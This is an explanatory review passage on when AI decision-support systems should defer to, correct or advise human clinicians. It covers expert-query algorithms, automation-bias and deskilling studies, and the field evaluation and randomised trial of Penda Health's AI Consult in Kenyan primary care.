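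MixUCB observes the result of every action it takes, unlike a system with abstentive feedback. This makes it better suited to treatments whose results are soon known than to diagnoses that nobody checks.

MixUCB also allows for experts who sometimes choose badly. In one simulation, the expert would pick an option worth 1 over two worth 0 only 58% of the time. The two versions of MixUCB that followed this expert's choices earned less in total than a method that never asks the expert. MixUCB did better on heart-disease records and medical images, but there the simulated expert always gave the right answer. Su and colleagues prove that their guarantee is at least as good as that of the method that never asks only if the expert's choices are, on average, close to the best available. The longer the system will run, the closer they have to be, because a system that sees its own results can eventually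 learn without help.

### Correcting an expert's answer

A biased expert can still be useful to a system that doesn't have to adopt the expert's answer. Suppose a system predicts patients' scores on a 30-point memory test a year from now. Two patients look identical to it, so it predicts 24 for both, but one will score 27 and the other 21. A specialist can tell them apart but always predicts 3 points too low. The loss from a prediction is the square of its error, and asking the specialist adds 1.

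| | First patient | Second patient | Average squared error | Total with fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 27 | 21 | | |
| Ignore the specialist | 24 | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| Adopt the specialist's answer | 24 | 18 | 9 | 10 |
| Add 3 to the specialist's answer | 27 | 21 | 0 | 1 |

A rule that could only adopt or ignore the answer would never ask this specialist, although the answers contain everything the system needs.

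The example follows one in Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), *A Query Is Not a Commitment*. Their method, Response-Aware UCB, chooses an expert and a rule for correcting the expert's answer before it receives that answer. The correction can depend on how far the answer is from the system's own prediction, so the rule might shrink extreme answers more than moderate ones. The method learns a rule for each expert and a shared rule that helps with new experts, and blends the two according to how well each has worked.

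Early corrections to an expert's answers are poor, which can make a useful expert look worthless. If the system then stops asking that expert, the corrections never improve. The method therefore gives a bonus to experts whose corrected answers might still prove good. This optimism leads the system to collect more information, because the uncertain option here is asking an expert. In the memory clinic, optimism failed because it favoured options that reveal nothing.

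Montreuil and colleagues compare their system with an ideal one that knows the best correction for each expert but, like theirs, must commit to it before seeing the answer. With high probability, total regret (the extra loss relative to this ideal) grows no faster than the square root of the number of cases, times a logarithm. The proof requires bounded errors, a fixed formula for each expert's best correction, and expected losses that are linear in the known features of the case. It also requires that asking doesn't change the outcome and that the system always learns the outcome afterwards.

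The last two conditions are reasonable for weather forecasts, but neither holds for diagnosis. A senior's answer can change the treatment, which can change the patient's later test scores, and the correct diagnosis may not be known for years. An intermediary treats the senior's answer as correct, so a clinic that wants to correct its seniors needs outside evidence, such as long-term follow-up or a panel's diagnoses for a sample of patients. It could then use a confusion matrix for each senior to correct their diagnoses.

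On four streams of data, one synthetic and three from weather records, the method's total cost was 2% to 7% lower than that of the best rival that used experts' answers uncorrected. Most of the gain probably came from the corrections, because a more standard rule for choosing experts matched the method on three of the four streams when given the same corrections. The experts in these tests were simulated sensors and prediction programs, and a human expert's bias is probably less stable. A specialist who hears that the software adds 3 points might start adding them too, and the correction would overshoot.

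### When requests form a queue

If one senior expert handles every request, each request delays the ones behind it. Saketos and colleagues designed their pessimistic rule for this situation. In their model, every waiting case adds a penalty each round, and the system receives the right answer only when the expert reaches the case.

In their experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, the expert's time costs 0.25 and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. The expert has a 35% chance of finishing a case in any round, so a case takes 2.9 rounds on average, and each place in the queue adds about 0.09 to the price of a request. From their formulas, these are the prices in the final round:

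| Cases already waiting | Price of a request |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.91 |
| 8 (queue full) | No request possible |

The system asks the expert only if the chance of an error is higher than the threshold. So if an answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, the system sends it to the expert when no cases are waiting, but keeps it when three are waiting. Before the final round, a request may also delay cases that haven't arrived yet, so the threshold with an empty queue can be higher than 0.31.

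In every round, the rule calculates the threshold for asking the expert and compares it with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy. It asks less readily when the queue is long, so it does most of its learning when the expert has time. If the model's accuracy at every confidence level is clearly above or below the threshold, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root of that number. Saketos and colleagues prove that no method can do better than this, apart from logarithmic factors. They assume that the patterns in the flow of cases and the expert's speed don't change over time, so the proof doesn't cover a workload that rises every Monday.

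They also tested a simple rule that accounts for the queue but assumes the model's confidence is accurate. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it had 20 to 65 times the regret of their best learning rule. Even when all 20 of a model's answers to a question agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. On maths problems, where confidence was more informative, the simple rule was competitive.

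A clinic would have to adapt the model, because it assigns the same penalty to every delay, while some patients can't wait. Under the rule, a patient who would see the senior on a quiet day can also be sent home on a busy day with the same test results. The clinic can reduce this problem by sending patients to the senior whenever the chance of error exceeds a set limit, however long the queue. If it also records the queue length at each decision, it can check whether mistakes are more common on busy days.

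### No expert to practise with

A builder may have to decide, before any expert is available, when the system should ask for help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench ("yield and request control"), a set of tests for this problem. A program called the novice has mastered its training tasks and never needed help with them. It then faces unfamiliar tasks alongside an expert. At every step a rule determines which of them is in control, so the novice can also take control back.

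The benchmark has 19 environments: three grid mazes with obstacles such as locked doors, 11 video games and five tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions. The test versions differ from the training versions, for example with larger mazes or blocks in new colours. The experts are programs that do well on the test versions. The score is the reward for the task minus a penalty for each step the expert controls, combined over a range of penalty sizes.

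Most rules for when to ask an expert have a threshold, which is hard to choose without an expert available. Danesh and colleagues simulate the situation by training a weaker novice on only a few of the training tasks and using the original novice as the expert. They pick the threshold that works best for this pair. A hospital could do the same for a new kind of scan by training a weak model on a small share of its existing scans and using its full model as the expert. It would need a rough idea of how badly the full model does on the new scans, because the weak model should do about as badly on the old ones. The researchers left out environments where they couldn't get a close enough match.

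They compared 23 methods, including several based on the novice's confidence and others based on Deep SVDD, a program that learns what familiar inputs look like and flags the rest. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking the expert at random, with the rate chosen in the simulation, was among the strongest methods. UMPIRE beat random requests in its own tests, but unlike these methods, it could learn from the expert's answers.

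All the methods fell well short of a rule trained on the test tasks with the real expert, particularly in the games and robot tasks. Choosing thresholds with the real expert instead of the simulation made little difference except in two games, so the simulation wasn't the main cause of the gap. Using candidate rules trained on the test tasks brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. This suggests that a single threshold on confidence or unfamiliarity is often too simple a rule, even when it is set well.

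The confidence methods clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. This matters for the theory of irreversible mistakes because Plaut and colleagues suggest that a detector like Deep SVDD could supply the measure of similarity their algorithm needs. One detector's results in games and robot tasks don't rule out this use in medicine, but a clinic should test any such detector against both the model's own confidence and random requests for help before relying on it to prevent disasters.

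## How users respond to the system's advice

Jarrett and colleagues' formulas assume that juniors follow every proposal, so they overrate proposals that juniors ignore. The formulas also leave out what juniors know. A junior who uses that knowledge to reject only the wrong proposals does better than one who follows them all.

### What a proposal is worth when the junior can refuse it

Call the probability that the junior adopts a proposal *c*. For the first patient in the earlier example, the model gave "normal" a probability of 0.55 and the junior's "mildly impaired" 0.35. An interruption cost 0.1 and a request 0.6. The chance of error is 0.45 if the junior adopts the proposal and 0.65 if they don't, so intervening costs

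0.45*c* + 0.65(1 − *c*) + 0.1 = 0.75 − 0.20*c*

Accepting the user's answer has an expected loss of 0.65, so intervening is better than accepting only if *c* is above 0.5. In general, *c* has to be larger than k_int divided by the gap between the model's probabilities for its own answer and for the user's. Here that ratio is 0.1/0.20. Intervening is better than a request to the senior only if *c* is above 0.75. If juniors adopt 60% of proposals, *c* is 0.6, so the clinic should send this patient to the senior. On days when the senior is away, the system should intervene if *c* is above 0.5.

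Two clinics can have the same *c* and get very different results. Let *a* be the share of correct proposals that juniors adopt when their own diagnosis is wrong, and *b* the share of wrong proposals they adopt when their own diagnosis is right. For this patient, intervening reduces the chance of error by

0.55*a* − 0.35*b*

If juniors adopt 60% of proposals regardless of quality, the reduction is 0.12. If they adopt 80% of the correct proposals and 30% of the wrong ones, overall compliance is still about 60%, but the reduction is about 0.34. Adopting every proposal would give a reduction of only 0.20.

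A low *a* means that users ignore right advice, and a high *b* is automation bias. The clinic's software can record *c* directly by logging whether the junior changed the diagnosis. Estimating *a* and *b* requires the right answer, which an intervention doesn't reveal, so the clinic would have to send a random sample of its interventions to the senior afterwards.

### Following wrong advice

Experiments in which researchers plant the errors give the clearest estimates of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when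 it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. A tool that was wrong this often in practice would probably lose its users' trust, but the gap between inexperienced and experienced readers is a concern for an intermediary, because its users are juniors.

Language models have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The second group scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course clearly didn't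 prevent automation bias, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy on 72 physicians. Three of the six cases came with planted errors. One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers calculated from the ratings of three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

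A clinic could use the traffic light too, but should expect a smaller benefit. Other models can easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted into good advice, but they are less likely to detect a mistake that the advising model made itself, because they may make the same one.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of compliance, using a layout close to the intermediary's. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the reply of CORA, a language-model system that cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's reply, and could then change their own answer.

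Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. They adopted 64.3% of CORA's correct answers when they had been wrong, and gave up 35.4% of their own correct answers when CORA was wrong. If the memory clinic's juniors behaved like this, the loss from intervening for the first patient would be about 0.52, slightly less than the 0.55 under full compliance. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement in accuracy may have come from thinking twice.

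When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no cited passage seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Such a passage can concern the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't vary the citations at random. Still, a clinic that adds sources so that juniors can check the system's proposals should test whether they do.

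Errors that a system makes on its own are harder to interpret than errors that researchers plant in its advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision-support tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Part of that gap may exist because the tool fails on cases that clinicians also find difficult.

The form of an explanation also affects how users respond to advice. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) in which radiologists did best when a language model showed its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This creates a conflict for the memory clinic, because a ranked list fits the FDA's guidance better than a single proposal. Pictures of what an AI relied on are not a dependable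 safeguard. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and showing them such pictures didn't remove the effect.

### Ignoring right advice

The opposite failure is to give the system's advice too little weight compared with one's own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues concluded that radiologists do this, from an experiment in which 227 of them read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The data were released in 2025 as a public data set, Collab-CXR. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the 15 findings for which the AI gave a prediction, using the average judgement of five expert radiologists as the standard. The radiologists were right 90.09% of the time without the AI and 90.61% with it, so the AI's predictions prevented only about one error in twenty.

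Among radiologists with similar calibration, those who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 percentage points less from the AI. Among those with similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was one standard deviation closer to their real accuracy gained 0.49 points more. This makes sense, because people who know how often they are wrong can better judge when to defer to the AI. These are associations, so they don't prove that teaching juniors to judge their own accuracy would make advice more useful. But a clinic that already has juniors mark each diagnosis "sure" or "unsure" could check for the same pattern.

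*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied the routine use of an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs, following 389 radiologists at a large hospital system through 117,063 scans. The radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's all-clears but only 84% of its flags. They rejected 30% of flags in the first year and 12% in the second.

The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. It's impossible to tell which from the study, because most scans had no independent diagnosis. Patient mortality was roughly unchanged after the AI arrived, which is mildly reassuring. For the first patient in the memory clinic, a request would be the better choice at an adoption rate of 70%, and intervening would be better at 88%. But the clinic shouldn't use agreement rates as its *c*, because radiologists would have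 found many of the flagged clots without help.

Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. Those who inspected about a quarter of the alerts by moving the cursor over them agreed with 91% of flags. Agreement was 81% both among those who inspected few alerts (8%) and among those who inspected many (45%). Those who inspected few probably bypassed the AI, while those who inspected many examined its findings and sometimes disagreed. A clinic should therefore record whether juniors open a proposal as well as whether they adopt it, since unread and rejected proposals need different remedies.

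*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another real-world trial, in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's material from those of doctors who hadn't. The researchers interpret this as evidence that doctors didn't copy the chatbot's assessments, but we would also expect this result if doctors had paid little attention to the assessments.

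### Do people and machines do better together?

Even when advice helps users, they may still do worse than the system would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

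Medical trials since then mostly fit this pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to use their usual resources with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians with AI beat those with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but they weren't clearly better than the AI alone. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study weren't more accurate than CORA alone either.

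A clinic that now relies on juniors alone therefore has fairly good reason to add a model. The evidence that a junior makes a strong model more accurate is much weaker, and doing so will become harder as models improve.

However, most of these tests give the physician and the model the same written case, whereas a junior may have information the model lacks, for example from speaking to the retired teacher's daughter. There is also some evidence that a person's interpretation can improve a model's. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists did better with AI support, and an AI supported by radiologists became more accurate and better calibrated. This is a reason to design the intermediary to use the junior's answer as evidence, rather than only ask the junior to reconsider.

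### Losing skills and learning from advice

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight polyps. It compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

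The study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so something else, such as workload, may have changed at the same time. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the AI-assisted examinations, which is below the rate before the AI arrived. In trials, such tools usually increase detection, so patients or working conditions had probably changed as well. The doctors were experienced, so the study can't show what happens to trainees.

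Deskilling is plausible, but this study is too weak to establish how large it is. A clinic can look for it by having juniors work without the software in occasional sessions and sending some of those patients to the senior. It can also examine the first diagnoses juniors record before seeing any advice, but a junior who expects the software to catch mistakes may put in less effort, which would look the same in the record as a loss of skill.

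Users can also learn from advice, though this seems to depend on how they receive it. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments in which people made nutrition choices with help from a simulated AI. In the first, participants saw a recommendation and an explanation before choosing, and they chose better but didn't learn. In the second, they made a choice before seeing both, with the same result. In the third, they saw only the explanation and had to reach their own conclusion, and they both chose better and learned.

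The second experiment uses the same layout as the intermediary, so committing to a diagnosis first may keep the junior in practice without teaching them anything new. But clinicians who used AI Consult in Kenya appeared to learn, since over time they made fewer errors before seeing its advice. The experiment's result may therefore not carry over to professionals who meet the same problems every day. The memory clinic could test this by sometimes replacing the proposed diagnosis with a reason to reconsider, such as a test score unusually low for someone with the patient's education.

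### Learning which help suits each person

Modiste, the system in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, learns from each person's results which kind of help to offer. For each new case, one version finds the most similar cases the person has handled and calculates the person's error rate on them under each kind of help. It then picks the kind with the lowest estimated error, after adjusting the estimates somewhat in favor of kinds it has rarely tried.

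Bhatt, Chen and colleagues tested Modiste on 80 online participants, 30 of whom classified 100 images of animals. For each image, they worked alone, saw a model's prediction or saw how other people had labelled it. The researchers had corrupted some images so that each kind of help was reliable only for certain animals. By the last ten images, participants with Modiste made fewer errors than those who always got the same kind of help and those whose help followed a majority vote of policies learned from earlier participants.

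The other 50 participants answered 60 questions on subjects such as biology and foreign policy, with or without a language model's answers. Here Modiste did no better than always showing the answers, because most people did better with them. However, it often withheld them on maths questions, where the model was weak, from people who were good at maths. That model dates from 2022, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions. Personalised help is therefore most promising where a model still makes mistakes that some users can avoid. The groups were also small, with five people per method in the image task and ten in this one.

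Modiste requires feedback after every decision on whether the person was right, and an intermediary usually doesn't have it. To learn whether proposals help a particular junior, the clinic would have to show a proposal, let the junior decide, and then have the senior examine the patient anyway. At eight such examinations a week, it would take almost two months to collect 60 results for one junior, the number Modiste had for each person in the question task. A clinic could start with one policy for all its juniors and adjust it for individuals as results come in.

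### Showing a prediction only when it helps

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, propose estimating the effect of advice directly. For each case, their system estimates how often people would be wrong without a prediction and with it, and the difference is the value of showing it. If juniors misdiagnose 30% of a certain kind of patient alone and 22% with the model's prediction, showing it is worth 0.08. That is less than the 0.1 penalty for an interruption, so the intermediary should not show it. The error rate with the prediction already reflects how people respond to right and wrong advice, so the clinic doesn't have to estimate *a* and *b* separately.

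If the system may show predictions for at most 30% of cases, it chooses the 30% where showing them has the highest value, excluding any where the value is negative. It learns from records in which different people judged the same cases with and without help. It estimates how likely each possible answer is to be right and how often people miss that answer, when it is right, with and without help.

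In recorded judgements of whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, people were right about 79% of the time alone and 76% when they always saw a model's prediction. Showing the prediction selectively, for up to 30% of emails, raised accuracy to about 81%. A simpler rule, which showed predictions for the emails that looked hardest to classify, never did better than showing none, so advice doesn't necessarily help in difficult cases.

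The researchers then ran two live studies with 545 participants, who each classified 20 items. The system decided when to show some participants a prediction, while the others decided when to ask for one. On noisy images, accuracy was 80% when the system chose and 77% when people chose. On emails, there was no clear difference (82% and 83%).

One reason may be that people were less willing to follow advice they hadn't asked for. On the same set of emails, they agreed with 96% of the predictions they had requested but only 85% of those shown without a request. Asking may not explain the whole gap, since people tend to ask when they are unsure and ready to change their minds. If participants had followed every prediction the system showed them, their accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82%.

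An intermediary always makes its proposals without being asked, so studies in which doctors choose to consult a chatbot may overstate how often junior doctors would adopt those proposals. A clinic could add a button that lets juniors request the model's suggestion after entering a diagnosis, and have the model interrupt only when the estimated benefit is large.

### Narrowing the options

A system can also influence a decision by removing options. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, built one that works as follows:

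1. An AI scores every option, and the system rescales the scores so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
2. The system adds a small random bonus to every score except the best one.
3. It offers the person only the options within a distance ε of the best. If ε is 1, the person has a free choice. If it is close to 0, only the AI's favourite remains.
4. To find a good ε, a search program splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tries the midpoint of each half with real users. It drops the parts that do clearly worse, then halves the rest and repeats.

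The random bonus makes average results change smoothly with ε, so testing one value also provides information about nearby values. Because the range of ε includes free choice by the user and almost pure AI control, the best setting should on average be at least as good as the user or the AI alone.

The researchers tested this on 1,600 people playing a game in which they had to stop a wildfire by choosing which burning square to put out next. The AI alone played much better than people alone. With ε at about 0.1, people with help scored 29.65% higher than people without it and 2.31% higher than the AI alone. This is complementarity, though the margin over the AI is small and the game is a toy task.

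For the first patient in the memory clinic, the rescaled scores would be 1 for "normal", 0.56 for "mildly impaired" and 0 for "at risk of dementia". If we ignore the random bonus, an ε of 0.5 would leave only the first two options. But the model gives the third a 10% probability, and a junior who had noticed signs of dementia would have no way to enter that diagnosis. The clinic would at least need to add an option to call the senior. It would also have to consider whether removing diagnoses "directs" a professional's judgement, because that could bring the software under the FDA's device rules.

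### When the presentation changes the judgement

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) treats how a system presents its output as another decision to optimise. For each case, the system chooses whether to ask a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the model's. It learns from records of past interactions to predict the final answer and the truth under each combination of choices. It adds the expected error to the cost of asking and strongly favours the combinations with the lowest total.

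Suppose the model alone would misdiagnose 20% of similar patients. A doctor would misdiagnose 12% without seeing the model's answer and 9% after seeing it. If asking the doctor adds a penalty of 0.05, the totals are 0.20 for the model alone, 0.17 for the doctor alone and 0.14 for the doctor with the model's answer, so the system asks the doctor and shows the answer. If the clinic gets busier and the penalty rises to 0.15, the totals are 0.20, 0.27 and 0.24, and the system relies on the model alone. The predictions stay the same, so the clinic doesn't have to retrain anything when the penalty changes.

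Gao and colleagues tested the method on simulated people fitted to real behaviour, on recorded interactions between radiologists and AI, and on house-price predictions. It did about as well as the alternatives or better. It hasn't yet been tested on live users, and a clinic can use it only for ways of presenting advice that the clinic's records cover well.

Presentation matters even more when the intermediary calls the senior, because the senior's diagnosis becomes training data. If the senior sees the model's answer first and drifts towards it, the model trains partly on its own mistakes, and the clinic's records will show growing agreement that doesn't reflect better diagnosis. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment by Bondi and colleagues (2022) in which people did better if they knew that an AI had deferred a case to them but didn't see its prediction. The clinic should therefore hide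 the model's answer, and preferably the junior's too, until the senior has entered a diagnosis.

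## Testing and running an intermediary in a clinic

An intermediary that does well on old records can still fail in a clinic, where the software may be slow, the notes incomplete and the waiting room full. The fullest field evidence comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its AI Consult software checks the work of clinical officers, who aren't doctors but diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of training and a supervised internship. They often have no specialist to ask.

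### What AI Consult does

As a clinical officer fills in a patient's record, AI Consult checks the complaint, examination, tests, diagnosis and treatment in turn. It sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means the model flagged no problems. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave their decision unchanged.

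OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult pointed out the anaemia, and the officer added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

Green corresponds to the intermediary's "accept" option and red to "intervene". Yellow is a milder intervention that takes almost no time unless the officer opens it. AI Consult has no "request" option. It can suggest a referral, but it can't hand the case to a doctor.

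The model also wasn't trained on Kenyan doctors' answers. Instead, Penda's staff wrote a prompt containing local guidelines and examples of green, yellow and red cases, which they revise by hand. The model doesn't give a probability for each diagnosis, so Penda can't set a penalty for interruptions as the memory clinic does. The examples in the prompt determine how serious a problem must be before the software interrupts.

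Adding a request option would take a lot of doctors' time. Penda has over 1,000 visits a day, and even in its best weeks about a fifth ended with a red alert unresolved. Spending ten minutes on each of those roughly 200 visits would take doctors about 33 hours a day. Penda could start with a random tenth of these visits, which would take about three hours a day and show where the model tends to be wrong.

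### The version that waited to be asked

In the first version, introduced in February 2024, officers had to click a button to get advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that they did so in only about 60% of visits. In the system logs analysed in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026), use rose from 4% to 47% over eight months, so the 60% may describe a later period. Officers tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues warn that a system clinicians must choose to consult misses the mistakes of overconfident clinicians, because they see no reason to ask.

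In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 visits in which officers had used the button to ask for advice. The officer changed nothing in response in 62% of these visits. The officers' first notes contained a safety risk in 547 visits, and the advice led them to remove or reduce it in 118 (22%). The advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits, and officers followed it at least partly in 67 of those (58%).

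These figures are unreliable evidence that officers preferred bad advice to good. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the model had often endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes, so the officer could "follow" the advice by doing nothing.

### When to check and when to interrupt

In January 2025, Penda introduced a second version that runs automatically at every visit. The team first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. The software now runs whenever the officer finishes typing in an important field and moves to another.

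This caused a new problem in testing. When an officer acknowledged a red alert while writing the next section, the software treated the click as a sign that the section was finished. It then checked the half-written text and raised another red alert. The engineers fixed this by having the software ignore such clicks.

Penda also had to avoid alert fatigue, in which people ignore warnings because they receive too many. Early on, the model raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required officers to write far more than usual, so Penda relaxed the rule. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, because officers need those readings to choose tests and make a diagnosis. The software had also been prompting officers to record children's blood pressure, which Penda doesn't routinely measure.

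Response time became a problem only after release. With many officers using the software at once, responses arrived too late to be useful. Penda discovered this by watching officers at work, and its engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also chose GPT-4o over slower models that reason at length before answering. The green tick saves time too, because without it officers waited in case a warning was still coming. A memory clinic has longer appointments, so it could probably wait for a slower, more accurate model.

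### Silent running and the "left in red" rate

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics could see AI Consult's responses. For the others, it checked their notes and stored its responses without showing them. This let Penda compare clinicians who saw the alerts with clinicians whose notes would have triggered them.

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the notes was red. When an officer corrects a problem, the software checks again and the colour usually changes, so a high rate means that officers didn't see, didn't read or decided not to act on the alerts.

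In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with something in red, so showing the alerts made almost no difference. Without the silent group, Penda might have thought the alerts were working, because more than 60% of visits ended with nothing in red.

In March, Penda began coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic gave weekly feedback, and each officer saw how their own "left in red" rate compared with their colleagues' rates. The rate fell to 20% among officers who saw the alerts and stayed near 40% in the silent group. Penda had also just made the software faster and more reliable, so coaching may not explain all of the fall. Among officers with the highest rates, the rates rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect these officers had lost interest.

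A rate that managers track and reward can also fall for the wrong reasons. The model that raises an alert also judges whether the officer has resolved it, so an officer may be able to clear it by adding a sentence to the notes. Korom and colleagues therefore compared the final colours with independent doctors' ratings:

| Part of the visit | Error rate when left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
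|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |

The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment but not about tests. The last column shows AI Consult's erroneous acceptances. Coaching officers to respond to red alerts does not reduce these errors.

Running a system silently also creates an ethical problem. In the silent group, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which AI Consult had raised several red alerts that the officer couldn't see. Before running a system silently, a clinic should decide who will read the most urgent alerts and how quickly, even if acting on them weakens the comparison.

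### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. (The groups in their table add up to 39,579, apparently because someone swapped two digits.) A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which officers had seen AI Consult's responses. From March onwards, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

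The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* suggests that the unusually high starting rates and the non-standard measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. Doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

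The doctors also saw only the notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. By the end, officers with AI Consult were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 in the other group.

Among officers with AI Consult, the share of visits in which at least one part was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the silent group. Officers had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the software pointed them out. They may also have learned to write notes that the software would not flag.

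The improvement came with longer visits, a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. Over 1,000 visits, the difference adds up to about 57 hours of officers' time, which a clinic should include when it decides how much burden to assign to an interruption.

OpenAI, which sells the model, funded the study, chose the doctors who rated the visits and helped analyse the data and write the paper. Most of the other authors worked for Penda. These conflicts of interest are a good reason to give more weight to the trial that followed, though they don't make the results wrong. OpenAI had no role in designing or analysing that trial, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult.

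### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or being harmed by a mistake such as a missed diagnosis. Doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as treatment failure.

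Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, so the adjustment reversed the direction of the slight difference in the raw rates.

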